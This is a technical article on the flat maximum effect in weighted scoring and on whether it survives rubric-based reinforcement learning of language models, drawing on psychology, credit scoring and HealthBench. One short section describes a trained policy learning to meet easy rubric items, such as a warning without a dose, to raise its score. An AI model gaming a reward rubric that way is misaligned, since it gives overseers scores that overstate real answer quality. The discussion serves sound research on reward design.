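# Whether the flat maximum effect on predictor weights survives optimization pressure

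## Predictor weights, rubrics and training against a score

The flat maximum effect is a statistical finding about scores that combine several measurements to make a prediction. When the measurements tend to rise and fall together, the score predicts almost as well over a wide range of weights as it does with the best possible ones. Psychologists worked this out in the 1970s, largely using data about students and psychiatric patients, and it has since been a reason not to argue over how many points each line of a scoring sheet should carry. Developers now train language models on such scoring sheets, known as rubrics. A model in training changes its answers in response to the score, whereas students' grades stayed the same when a psychologist tried new weights. Whether the weights still matter so little during training is therefore a separate question.

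### Cues, composites and the flat maximum

Several of the early examples come from graduate admissions. A department wants to know which applicants will do well, and each file holds a test score, an undergraduate grade average and some letters of recommendation. Each of these measured attributes is a cue. The outcome is what the department wants to predict, such as the ratings that faculty will give the student a few years later. A composite is the weighted sum of the cues.

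In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compares an applicant who has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would not make sense because the two cues are on different scales, so statisticians first standardize each cue by subtracting the pool's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If, for illustration, the pool averages 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25, the first applicant's standardized scores are +2.0 and −0.8, and the second's are +0.6 and +0.8. Unit weights are equal weights on standardized cues, with each cue scored so that higher values predict a better outcome. They put the second applicant ahead by 1.4 to 1.2. Doubling the weight on the test puts the first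 applicant ahead by 3.2 to 2.0.

Weights can decide a single case, but the flat maximum effect concerns the pool as a whole. Changing the weights reverses the order of two applicants only if each is stronger on some cue. Where the cues correlate positively, an applicant who beats another on the test will more often than not beat them on grades too, so the correlation between composite and outcome across the pool barely changes.

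The statistician S. S. Wilks showed in 1938 that different weighted sums of the same positively correlated variables tend to agree with each other. Psychologists came to the question while comparing experts with formulas. An early version is *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), but the study people usually cite is *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), by Dawes and Bernard Corrigan. They set the sign of each weight to match the direction in which its cue predicted the outcome, drew the size of the weight at random, and repeated this ten thousand times for each of five data sets. On average, the random composites predicted at least as well as the human judges, and equal weights did better still. Dawes reports that in the admissions data from the University of Oregon, the best-fitting weights produced a composite that correlated .54 with later faculty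 ratings, while equal weights produced .48. Weights fitted on half of the students and tested on the rest reached only .38, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its chance variation.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that equal weights lose little accuracy under quite general conditions. The analyst must know whether each cue predicts a higher or lower outcome, and the cues must correlate positively with one another. The analyst can then reverse the cues that predict a lower outcome, standardize all the cues and add them up. Wainer quotes Bert Green's comment that test makers had worked this way since the Army Alpha, the intelligence test of the First World War, by discarding poor questions and weighting the rest equally.

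Dawes credits the term "flat maximum" to an unpublished 1973 manuscript by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. It describes a plot of accuracy against predictor weights that is nearly flat around its peak. By 1986, this insensitivity to weights had a bad reputation because it kept researchers from telling rival models of judgment apart. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) defends it as a convenience, because practitioners can choose whichever model costs least to build. John and Edwards had dissented in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (1978), when enthusiasm for the effect was at its height. They accept that any weighting will do when cues are uncorrelated or positively correlated, but describe then-recent work in which the correlations are negative and the weights matter.

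Dawes also recommended simple weights when nobody can measure the outcome. His example is "professional self-actualization", which a department might want to predict but could not assess until some twenty years after the degree. People who write rubrics for language models are in much the same position. They have a fair idea of what makes an answer good, but no true quality scores to fit their weights to.

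### Rubrics with expert weights

A rubric is a list of requirements for an answer, usually with a point value for each. Each requirement is called an item, and a grader marks it as met or unmet. In prediction terms, an item is a cue with two values, and the real quality of the answer is the outcome.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known example of expert weighting. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and a model has to write the next reply in each. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 rubric items, although most of the conversations are synthetic. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a comparable Chinese benchmark, reports that the median HealthBench conversation has 11 items. The physicians could give each item any score from −10 to +10 except zero, with negative scores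 for things an answer should not do.

One case shows what the weights are for. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia is bleeding into a joint, that factor replacement (the missing clotting protein) has not stopped it, and that blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reproduce four of the items:

- telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, +10;
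- failing to direct the user to emergency help, −10;
- mentioning fluid resuscitation, +7;
- recommending factor replacement with a specific dose, +8.

The score is the sum of the points for the items that apply, divided by the sum of the positive points, here 25. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested mentioned fluids but neither called for help nor gave a dose, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points on these four items. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that a single conversation can score below zero; the protocol clips the final figure to the range from 0 to 1. An answer that opened with the call for help and mentioned fluids but gave no dose would earn 17 of 25, or 0.68. One that called for help and gave the dose but left out fluids would earn 0.72.

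In such a sum, points from one item can make up for the lack of another. *ExecRubrics* (2026) finds this additive aggregation in most current rubric systems, including other expert-written ones such as ProfBench and PRBench. Adding the points puts very different items on one scale. Items vary in how much effort or skill a model needs to satisfy them and, independently, in how much they contribute to the real quality of the answer. In the hemophilia case, the call for help takes one sentence and may save the patient, whereas a correct dose takes knowledge.

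Physicians wrote the rubric items, but a language model, called the judge, usually decides whether an answer meets them. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its judge. How far to trust these verdicts depends partly on how well physicians agree with each other. *ClinConsensus* measured this on its own items with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Agreement averaged 0.77 between two groups of physicians and was 0.76 between a GPT-5.1 judge and the physicians. But the judge was much stricter, passing 37% of the items while the two groups passed 51% and 54%. Longer answers can also influence automated grades, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 queries from clinicians.

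### From a rubric to a reward

HealthBench is a test for finished models, but using such a test for training requires only a small technical step. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones. For mathematics and code, the score can come from checking the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to questions without a single checkable answer by using a rubric to score the attempts.

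Their pipeline began with a language model that wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt from a reference answer, and labeled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers turned the labels into weights by hand: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge then marked every item separately, and in the version with explicit weights the reward was the weighted share of items met:

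$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 otherwise. Pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns points. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead sets all the weights equal, so that the reward is the fraction of items met, which is close to what Wainer would have advised.

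The model in training is the policy, a term that treats it as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. Many of the systems in Shan and Shao (2026), *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, update the policy with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, sixteen in the case of Gunjal and colleagues. Each answer gets its reward $r_g$, and from that an advantage, for which *SVoT* (2026) gives the usual formula:

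$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers that score above the group's average have a positive advantage, so the update makes them more probable and makes answers below the average less probable. A penalty term keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one training started from. The policy then generates new answers and the cycle repeats.

A made-up example shows where the weights enter. It has a group of four answers and a rubric with one essential item (weight 1.0), one important item (0.7) and one optional item (0.3).

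| Items the answer meets | Reward, expert weights | Advantage | Reward, equal weights | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Important and optional | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| All three | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| None | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |

The two columns of rewards correlate at .95, and both weightings favor the complete answer most. Yet equal weights push the policy away from the answer that meets only the essential item and toward the one that misses it, while the expert weights push it neither toward nor away from either answer. Under the formula, an item's weight, however large, also has no effect on an update when all the answers in the group meet the item or none do, because the item then adds the same amount to every reward and subtracting the mean removes that amount. *NGRPO* (2025) describes the limiting case, a group in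 which all rewards are identical and every advantage is zero.

### Two uses of a score

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it for control. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) dates to 1975. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The breakdown comes in degrees, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) ties its severity to how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The flat maximum effect is vulnerable to Goodhart's law because it depends on such a regularity, the positive correlation among cues.

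Whether anything puts pressure on that regularity depends on what the score is for. One use is to rank things that already exist. A department with twenty places and two hundred applicants needs the best twenty, and Dawes defended the correlation coefficient against critics by arguing that it reflects such rankings well. A hospital that compares two finished medical assistants on HealthBench is also ranking what already exists. The assistants' answers are written before anyone scores them, so changing the weights cannot change the answers or the correlations among the items they are scored on.

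The other use is to shape answers not yet written. Each update changes the policy that writes the next group of answers, so the correlations in those answers can differ from those in earlier ones. In the starting model's answers, a correct dose and a clear warning may go together because a careful answer tends to contain both. A few hundred updates later, they may still go together, or the policy may have learned to produce the warning without the dose. Optimization pressure is how far a process pushes answers toward a higher score. Picking the best of sixteen finished answers exerts a little, and a long training run can exert a great deal.

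The claim that "the weights do not matter" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that two sets of weights put a given collection of answers in nearly the same order. Anyone with stored verdicts can test this in minutes by computing both scores and correlating them. This sense is the closest to what Wilks, Dawes and Wainer studied.

Survival of the flat maximum effect can also mean that the trained policy stays the same when the weights change. To test this, a developer has to train the same starting model twice, changing only the weights, and compare how often the two resulting policies meet each rubric item. Two sets of weights that rank responses the same way at the start of training may still produce different policies, because small differences in advantage can add up over many updates, although they can also cancel out.

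Most people who choose weights care whether real quality stays the same. Checking this requires a held-out quality measure, meaning a judgment of the answers that was not used in the reward, such as a blind comparison by physicians. Physicians might rate two policies equally even if one writes noticeably longer and more cautious answers. Identical policies have identical quality, but that quality may be poor if both weightings reward the same easy items and the policies have learned to rely on them for their score.

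## The mathematics of insensitivity to weights, and its exception

Two sets of weights applied to the same applicants, or to the same stored answers, produce two composites. The correlation between the composites depends on the weights and on how the cues vary together, and one formula gives it exactly.

Suppose an applicant has scores $x_1,\dots,x_k$ on $k$ cues. One analyst chooses weights $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and computes the composite $A=a_1x_1+\dots+a_kx_k$. Another chooses $b_1,\dots,b_k$ and computes $B$ in the same way. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the cues, whose entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of cue $i$ with cue $j$ across the applicant pool. Its diagonal entries are the variances. If the cues are standardized, every variance is 1 and every covariance is a correlation.

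The term $a_ix_i$ in the first composite and the term $b_jx_j$ in the second have covariance $a_ib_j\Sigma_{ij}$. Adding this up over all pairs of $i$ and $j$ gives the covariance of the two composites, which matrix notation shortens to $a'\Sigma b$. The variance of $A$ is its covariance with itself, $a'\Sigma a$, and likewise for $B$. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

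$$\rho_{AB}=\frac{a'\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a'\Sigma a\cdot b'\Sigma b}}$$

Four standardized cues, with every pair correlating at $r$, can be combined using the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) or (4, 3, 2, 1). The covariance of the two weighted sums is $10+30r$, where the 10 comes from pairing each cue with itself and the $30r$ comes from pairing different cues. The variances are $4+12r$ and $30+70r$. At $r=0.5$, the correlation between the two sums is therefore $25/\sqrt{10\times 65}$, or 0.98. The table adds two harsher comparisons.

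| Correlation between every pair of cues | Equal weights and (4, 3, 2, 1) | (4, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4) | Equal weights and the first cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.53 | −0.44 | 0.16 |

When the cues correlate 0.5, an analyst can reverse the order of the weights and still get a composite that correlates 0.92 with the correct one. Cues that rise and fall together share most of their variation, and any set of positive weights picks up the shared part. At −0.3, the cues nearly cancel when added, and most of what remains comes from the differences between the weights. The variance of the unweighted sum is therefore 10 in the top row, 4 in the middle row and only 0.4 in the bottom row. Four cues cannot all correlate with each other below −1/3, because the variance of their sum would then be negative.

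Agreement between composites is one step away from accuracy, which is a correlation with the outcome. The step is simple if $A$ has the best-fitting weights. Whatever $A$ then leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every cue, so the correlation of $B$ with the outcome is that of $A$ multiplied by $\rho_{AB}$. A best-fitting composite that correlates .54 with the outcome loses about .01 if the analyst swaps it for one that correlates 0.98 with it. (The figures of .54 and .48 from the Oregon admissions data imply that those two composites correlated about .89.)

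When neither set of weights is the best one, the guarantee is much weaker. If $A$ correlates .50 with the outcome and .98 with $B$, then $B$'s correlation with the outcome can be anywhere from .32 to .66. People who write rubrics are in this position, so even if two weightings rank the answers similarly, one may track quality much better than the other.

### Many cues, and how much equal weights can lose

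Wilks proved the general result in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). As Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, summarizes it, the average correlation between two weighted sums of the same positively correlated cues differs from 1 by an amount on the order of $1/k$. Newman also uses a formula that makes the reason visible. For equal weights against any other set,

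$$\rho_{AB}^2=\frac{1+(k-1)\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r+c^2(1-\bar r)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between cues and $c$ is the standard deviation of the unequal weights divided by their mean. The formula is exact when all pairs of cues correlate equally. For positive $\bar r$, the term $(k-1)\bar r$ grows with every added cue and soon dwarfs the term that contains the weights. Suppose the weights are ranks, from $k$ for the most important cue down to 1 for the least, and the cues correlate 0.3. Ten cues then give a correlation of 0.975 between ranked and equal weights, and forty give 0.991.

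Uncorrelated cues do not show this convergence. Newman calculated the squared correlation between rank weights and equal weights for two to ten uncorrelated cues and found that it falls to about .79 at ten. With more cues it would keep falling toward .75, which is still high agreement.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked in 1975 how large the disagreement could get. The worst case among positive weights puts all the weight on a single cue, which reduces the formula to $\rho_{AB}^2=(1+(k-1)\bar r)/k$. For two cues that do not correlate negatively, the correlation is therefore at least .71, as McClelland (1978) points out in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. The correlation is much higher for realistic weights. With two uncorrelated cues and true weights in a ratio of three to one, equal weighting still correlates .89 with the true weighting, and at five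 to one the correlation is .83.

Wainer calculated how much accuracy is lost when a weight is wrong. Suppose the best weight for a single standardized cue is $\beta$ and the analyst uses $\beta-\gamma$ instead. The share of the outcome's variance that the score explains then falls by $\gamma^2$. An error of 0.1 in the weight lowers that share by 1 percentage point, and an error of 0.2 lowers it by 4. The maximum is flat because the loss is the square of the error, which is very small when the error is small.

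For $k$ uncorrelated cues, the losses add up. Wainer assumed that each best weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75 and that the analyst uses .5 for every cue, and put the expected loss below $k/96$. The integral omits the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2 on an interval half a unit long, so the correct figure is $k/48$. McClelland repeats the error in giving 2.1% as the maximum expected loss from equal weights with two cues; it should be 4.2%. The theorem drew a published comment in 1978, and Wainer returned to the subject that year in *On the Sensitivity of Regression and Regressors*. Laughlin's *A bayesian alternative to least squares and equal weighting coefficients in regression* then proposed a third way of choosing the weights.

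A factor of two barely changes Wainer's conclusion, but the theorem applies to fewer cases than its wording suggests. The squared best weights of uncorrelated standardized cues add up to the share of variance explained, which cannot exceed 1. Four cues with weights of .5 predict the outcome perfectly, so the assumptions cannot hold for a rubric with eleven items. Wainer also states that the expected loss shrinks when the cues correlate. If the errors in the weights are independent of each other, the expected loss stays the same in absolute terms, because the cross terms average to zero, but it shrinks as a share of the variance explained, which goes up. With two cues, it falls from 7.7% of the explained variance at a correlation of zero to 5.3% at a correlation of .5.

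### Weights that the data cannot pin down

If many sets of weights predict almost equally well, the data are not enough to tell which is right. In 2008 the psychologist Niels Waller introduced the term "fungible weights" for alternative sets that all explain the same share of the variance, slightly less than the best-fitting set does. Their composites also all correlate equally with the best-fitting composite. With two cues there are two such sets, and with three or more there are infinitely many.

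In one example, three cues correlate .2, .4 and .6 with the outcome and .1 to .3 with one another. The best-fitting weights are .07, .24 and .51, and they explain 41.9% of the variance. If the analyst accepts 41.0% instead, the weight on the first cue can be anything from about −.02 to .16, so it can more than double or change sign. Collecting more data does not narrow this range, because it comes from the shape of the maximum rather than from sampling error.

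Sampling error is a separate reason to use weights fixed in advance. It limited the fitted weights to .38 in the Oregon admissions data. In *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) show mathematically that, for choices between two options, regression is more likely to beat equal weights when the cues differ a good deal in how well they predict and when there are many observations per cue.

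*Why recognition is rational* (Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu, 2010) derives the best fixed weights to use when nobody knows how the cues relate to the outcome. It treats a fixed set of weights as an estimate of the true ones and measures its risk, the expected sum of squared differences between the two. The best set is the one with the smallest worst-case risk. This set depends only on the correlations among the cues and is the first eigenvector of their correlation matrix, meaning the weights that give the composite the greatest possible variance for a given sum of squared weights. In one of the paper's examples, the first of six cues correlates .6 with each of the others, which correlate .25 among themselves. The best fixed weights are .57 for the first cue and .37 for each of the rest.

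Zhao, Bhatia and Davis-Stober (2017), in *Low Dimensional Representations in Multi-Cue Judgment*, note that this rule gives equal weights when all the cues correlate equally and positively. The rule therefore justifies unit weights without any outcome data. This justification fails for the bottom row of the table. At −0.3, the equal-weight composite has the least variance of any with the same sum of squared weights, and the rule gives weights of opposite sign. An analyst who knows that higher values on every cue predict a better outcome would reject those weights, but could no longer use the rule to justify equal ones.

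### What has to be true of the cues

Getting the direction of each cue right matters most. If four equally weighted cues correlate 0.5 with one another, giving one of them the wrong sign produces a composite that correlates only 0.79 with the correct one. Changing the weights from equal to (4, 3, 2, 1) lowers the correlation far less, as does reversing those weights to (1, 2, 3, 4).

The cues also need comparable spread. A cue affects the ranking in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation, which is why Dawes and Wainer standardize the cues before adding them. Rubrics usually skip that step. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no item is largest, at 0.5, when half of the answers meet it, and falls to 0.14 when 98% do. A 10-point item that 98% of answers meet therefore spreads the scores by 1.4 points, slightly less than a 3-point item that half of them meet. The nominal weights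 may be a poor guide to which items separate one answer from another.

The choice of weights matters most when cues are negatively correlated, and with many cues those correlations can be hard to spot. The lowest value that all pairs of $k$ cues can share is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.33 for four cues but only −0.10 for eleven, the median number of items in a HealthBench conversation. With eleven cues, a rank-weighted composite correlates 0.98 with the equally weighted one if the pairs correlate 0.3, but only 0.50 if they correlate −0.09. Someone checking the correlations one by one would probably call −0.09 negligible.

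Finally, $\Sigma$ describes a particular population. Every row of the table uses the same weights, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 2, 1), and only the correlations among the cues change. Two weightings that agree in one pool will also agree in pools with a similar covariance matrix, but they may not agree in others. The pool can change when policies respond to the score. It can also change when someone selects the best members of a fixed pool, a problem decision analysts encountered in the 1970s.

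### Choosing among options that trade off

Decision analysts also add up weighted attributes, but they use the total to choose, say, a car or a budget, and the weights express what the chooser values. McClelland argued that the theorems of Wilks, Einhorn and Hogarth, and Wainer are correct but do not apply to this use. The hard choices are between options that are each better on some attribute.

An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A sum with positive weights never picks a dominated option, so removing all of them leaves the choice unchanged, but it does change the correlations. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, where a gain on one attribute always comes with a loss on another. With two attributes, the ranking by the first is the exact reverse of the ranking by the second. Much of the agreement between weightings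 in the full pool was about dominated options.

A milder filter has a similar effect. Suppose two normally distributed, standardized cues correlate 0.5, and a department keeps the applicants with the highest unweighted sums of the two. The last column compares equal weights with three-to-one weights among these applicants.

| Share of applicants kept | Correlation between the two cues | Correlation between the two composites |
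|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Top half | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Top quarter | −0.16 | 0.86 |
| Top tenth | −0.33 | 0.82 |
| Top hundredth | −0.55 | 0.73 |

An applicant with a mediocre test score needs excellent grades to reach the top tenth, so the two cues trade off there even though they go together in the full pool. If a department admits the top twenty of two hundred applicants, about sixteen would get in under both weightings, but the choice of who among the twenty deserves a fellowship would depend more on the weighting. The correlation between the composites falls gradually as selection tightens, and even in the top hundredth it is 0.73, well above what McClelland found on the frontier.

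Newman had already shown the problem using real products. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes, with up to 20 points for fuel economy and up to 3 for a small turning circle. Acceleration, quietness and crashworthiness all correlated negatively with fuel economy, even though every attribute was scored so that higher was better. Newman re-scored the cars with three other weightings. The Volvo 164E came first under the club's points, with 68. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, although it scored 59 under the club's points, behind seven other cars. McClelland counts choosing the BMW over the Volvo as a loss of 13%.

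Newman measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Tau ranged from .58 to .85 across the pairs of weightings and was .77 for the club's points against equal weights. For normally distributed scores, .77 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .94. A psychologist studying prediction would have called that a flat maximum, yet the two weightings recommended different cars. Equal weights gave the BMW 87 and the Volvo 86, so a buyer who looked at the margin would have seen that the choice was close.

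To see how large such losses can get, McClelland studied frontiers of the form $x_1^\alpha+x_2^\alpha=1$, with each attribute running from 0 to 1. At $\alpha=1$ the frontier is a straight line, and a gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. At $\alpha=8$ it bulges outward so far that one option offers .92 on both attributes, which leaves little conflict between them. In simulations with 5,000 options spread evenly along each curve, the correlation between the attributes was −.93 at $\alpha=2$, −.86 at $\alpha=3$ and −.73 at $\alpha=8$. McClelland concluded that two-attribute decisions typically involve correlations between −.7 and −1.

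When $\alpha=2$, the options lie on a quarter circle. For a person whose true weights are .75 and .25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in their evaluations of the options. But the person needs to find only one good option. The best option is (.95, .32), worth .79 under the true weights. Equal weights select (.71, .71), worth .71, which is 90% of the maximum. The correlation greatly exaggerates the loss from using equal weights, because neighboring points on a rounded frontier have nearly the same value. On a quarter circle, the share of the maximum value that wrong weights obtain equals the composite correlation for uncorrelated cues. The same holds for a sphere in four dimensions, so using equal weights in place of (4, 3, 2, 1) would keep 91% of the maximum, the figure in the middle row of the first table.

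Wrong weights lose more of the maximum when the frontier is flatter. At $\alpha=1.1$, equal weights lose 11.3% for someone whose true weights are .4 and .6, and up to 46.7% for someone who cares about only one attribute. At $\alpha=8$, they never lose more than 8.3%. The loss therefore depends on the shape of the trade-off as well as its sign, and a correlation alone is not enough to determine the shape.

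With more attributes, the average correlation between pairs moves closer to zero, because a gain on one attribute can be offset by losses on several others. But McClelland found that the average stays near its lowest possible value. When a Massachusetts school board considered six ways to divide a fixed budget among four programs, the attributes correlated −.33 on average, the minimum for four attributes, though individual pairs ranged from −.96 to +.73. For eight attributes with an average correlation of −.11, the lower bound on the squared correlation between equal and true weights is .03.

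Later work examined what happens when people ignore some attributes, which amounts to giving those attributes zero weight. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2006) ask in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* when fewer attributes are enough. Hogarth and Karelaia describe an earlier version of the simulations, with 21 options and six attributes that correlated positively, negatively or not at all. If the attributes differed in importance, a single one captured at least 90% of the total utility. If they correlated positively, it made little difference whether they were equally important. If they were equally important and correlated negatively, each further attribute the chooser considered improved the result. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by James Shanteau and Rickey Thomas, who called positively correlated environments "friendly" and found that rules based on a single cue did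 worse when the correlations were negative.

An additive model can approximate the choices of a shopper who follows a different rule, such as rejecting anything over a price limit. Negative correlations between attributes also make this approximation worse, a problem Johnson, Meyer and Ghose examined in *When Choice Models Fail* (1989). *Correlation conflict and choice* (1993) makes the related prediction that people will consider more of the information and make more trade-offs as the correlations become more negative.

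Both sides of the argument over how precise weights need to be have relied on the Denver police department's choice of handgun ammunition. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts rate 80 bullets on stopping effectiveness and on how unlikely they were to cause severe injury. The two ratings correlated −.98. Dawes presented the decision as a good application of unit weights. McClelland analyzed the same data and found that one of only three bullets ranks first whatever positive weights are used, and that with equal weights it is the middle one of the three. That bullet is the right choice for anyone whose true weight on stopping effectiveness is between .33 and .54, but it gives someone with a true weight of .7 only 65% of the available value.

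McClelland's remedy required less than a full set of expert weights. On the quarter-circle frontier, a person whose true weight is .25 keeps at least 95% of the maximum with any estimate between .1 and .4. In the police data, giving the more important attribute a weight of .67 and the other .33 kept at least 88% if the order was right. For Newman's cars, weights based on rank alone selected the same Volvo as the club's detailed points. Getting the order wrong lost much more value. A person with a true weight of .4 on stopping effectiveness who used .6 instead would get 64% of the available value.

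## Measurements on fixed data: human predictions and finished AI answers

The formulas give the disagreement between two weightings for any set of correlations, but the correlations in real data have to be measured. Psychologists had measured the flat maximum effect on old records before Wainer published a proof.

### Expert weights against random ones

Dawes and Corrigan came to study random weights while trying to explain why a weighted sum fitted to an expert's predictions usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does. In 1971, Dawes suggested that the sum keeps the expert's sound principles and drops the effects of headaches and boredom. If so, weights taken from an expert should also predict better than random weights.

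Dawes gave the details of the random-weights test in a 1972 talk. Each weight was the absolute value of a number drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. These weights are very uneven. For any two cues, one weight is more than three times the other in about 41% of draws. Drawing from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results. The table, from Dawes's 1979 article, gives correlations with the outcome, averaged over all the draws in the random-weights column.

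| Outcome | Human judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Regression, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
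| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The second and third columns of figures give the comparison most relevant to rubrics. Weights fitted to the judges beat random weights in only two rows, by .01 and .05, and lost or roughly tied in the others. Dawes withdrew the 1971 explanation with the words "I was wrong." The judges mostly contributed the choice of cues and the direction of each.

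Equal weights had to beat random ones in every row, because the equal-weight composite is the average of all the random composites, and an average of several valid predictors correlates with the outcome more strongly than those predictors do on average. A fairer test of flatness is how much of the best possible correlation each method keeps. Equal weights keep 74% to 100% of it, and random weights keep 65% to 87%. Picking weights at random would therefore noticeably reduce accuracy in most of these data sets.

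The psychiatric patients are the clearest exception to the advice to use equal weights. Their cues were eleven scales from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. According to Dawes, fitted weights overtake equal ones at 15 to 20 cases per cue. The psychiatric data had 78 and the Illinois data had 9, which explains why regression held up on new patients but not on new students. The best weights for the patients were so far from equal for a different reason, probably that those with high scores on the depression scale were less often psychotic, so the scale had to be reversed. The MMPI scales tend to rise together in disturbed patients, so a reversed scale correlates negatively with the rest.

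The evidence is narrower than five rows suggest, because two rows use the same ninety students and one uses ellipses. The admissions committee's .19 is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. Still, later work that Dawes cites supports having people code the features and a formula combine them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded predicted it.

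### One scorecard for several lenders

*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) defended the effect with two applications, credit scoring and predicting sudden infant death. If the effect holds in credit scoring, a lender can save money by using another lender's weights. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992), by Overstreet, Bradley and Kemp, tested this idea on ten credit unions in the southeastern United States. They averaged the weights from five credit unions' scoring models and applied the result to borrowers at the other five. At each of those five, the averaged weights performed very close to the credit union's own model.

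Andreeva, Ansell and Crook (2017), in *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, tried the same thing across borders with a store card issued in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. They had sixteen characteristics for applicants in all three countries, such as age, occupation and whether the applicant gave a home telephone number. The applications dated from 1998 and 1999. An account counted as bad if it fell two months behind. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen good account outscores a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 0.5.

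| Model | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, common characteristics | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| National weights, common characteristics | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National weights, all available characteristics | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Replacing shared weights with national weights gained at most 0.008. Adding the characteristics specific to each country, which included credit bureau records in two countries, gained between 0.015 and 0.050. Most earlier studies had favored custom models. Andreeva and colleagues count the 1992 credit union study among them, which is possible because "very close" can also mean slightly worse.

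The choice of weights still changed who would get a card. With the cutoff set to reject as many people as had fallen behind, the shared and national models made the same decision for about 92% of Belgians and 94% of the others. The Belgians accepted only by the national model had a median age of 25, compared with 29 for those accepted only by the shared model. They were also more likely to live with their parents. All of these people had already passed the lender's screening, because applicants who never got a card have no repayment record.

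### Changing the weights and changing the items

A rubric for AI answers allows the same comparison between reweighting old items and writing new ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made both changes in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. In their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a first list of items. If more than two of the sample answers meet an item, the item is too broad to separate them, so the model proposes two narrower ones.

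Each new item then has to pass two filters. The first removes items that favor answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o, and the second removes items that overlap with existing ones. The process stops after fifteen rejections. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

The researchers then scored pairs of finished answers and counted how often the better answer got the higher score. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and 10,200 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of human preferences. Either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B wrote the items and served as the judge.

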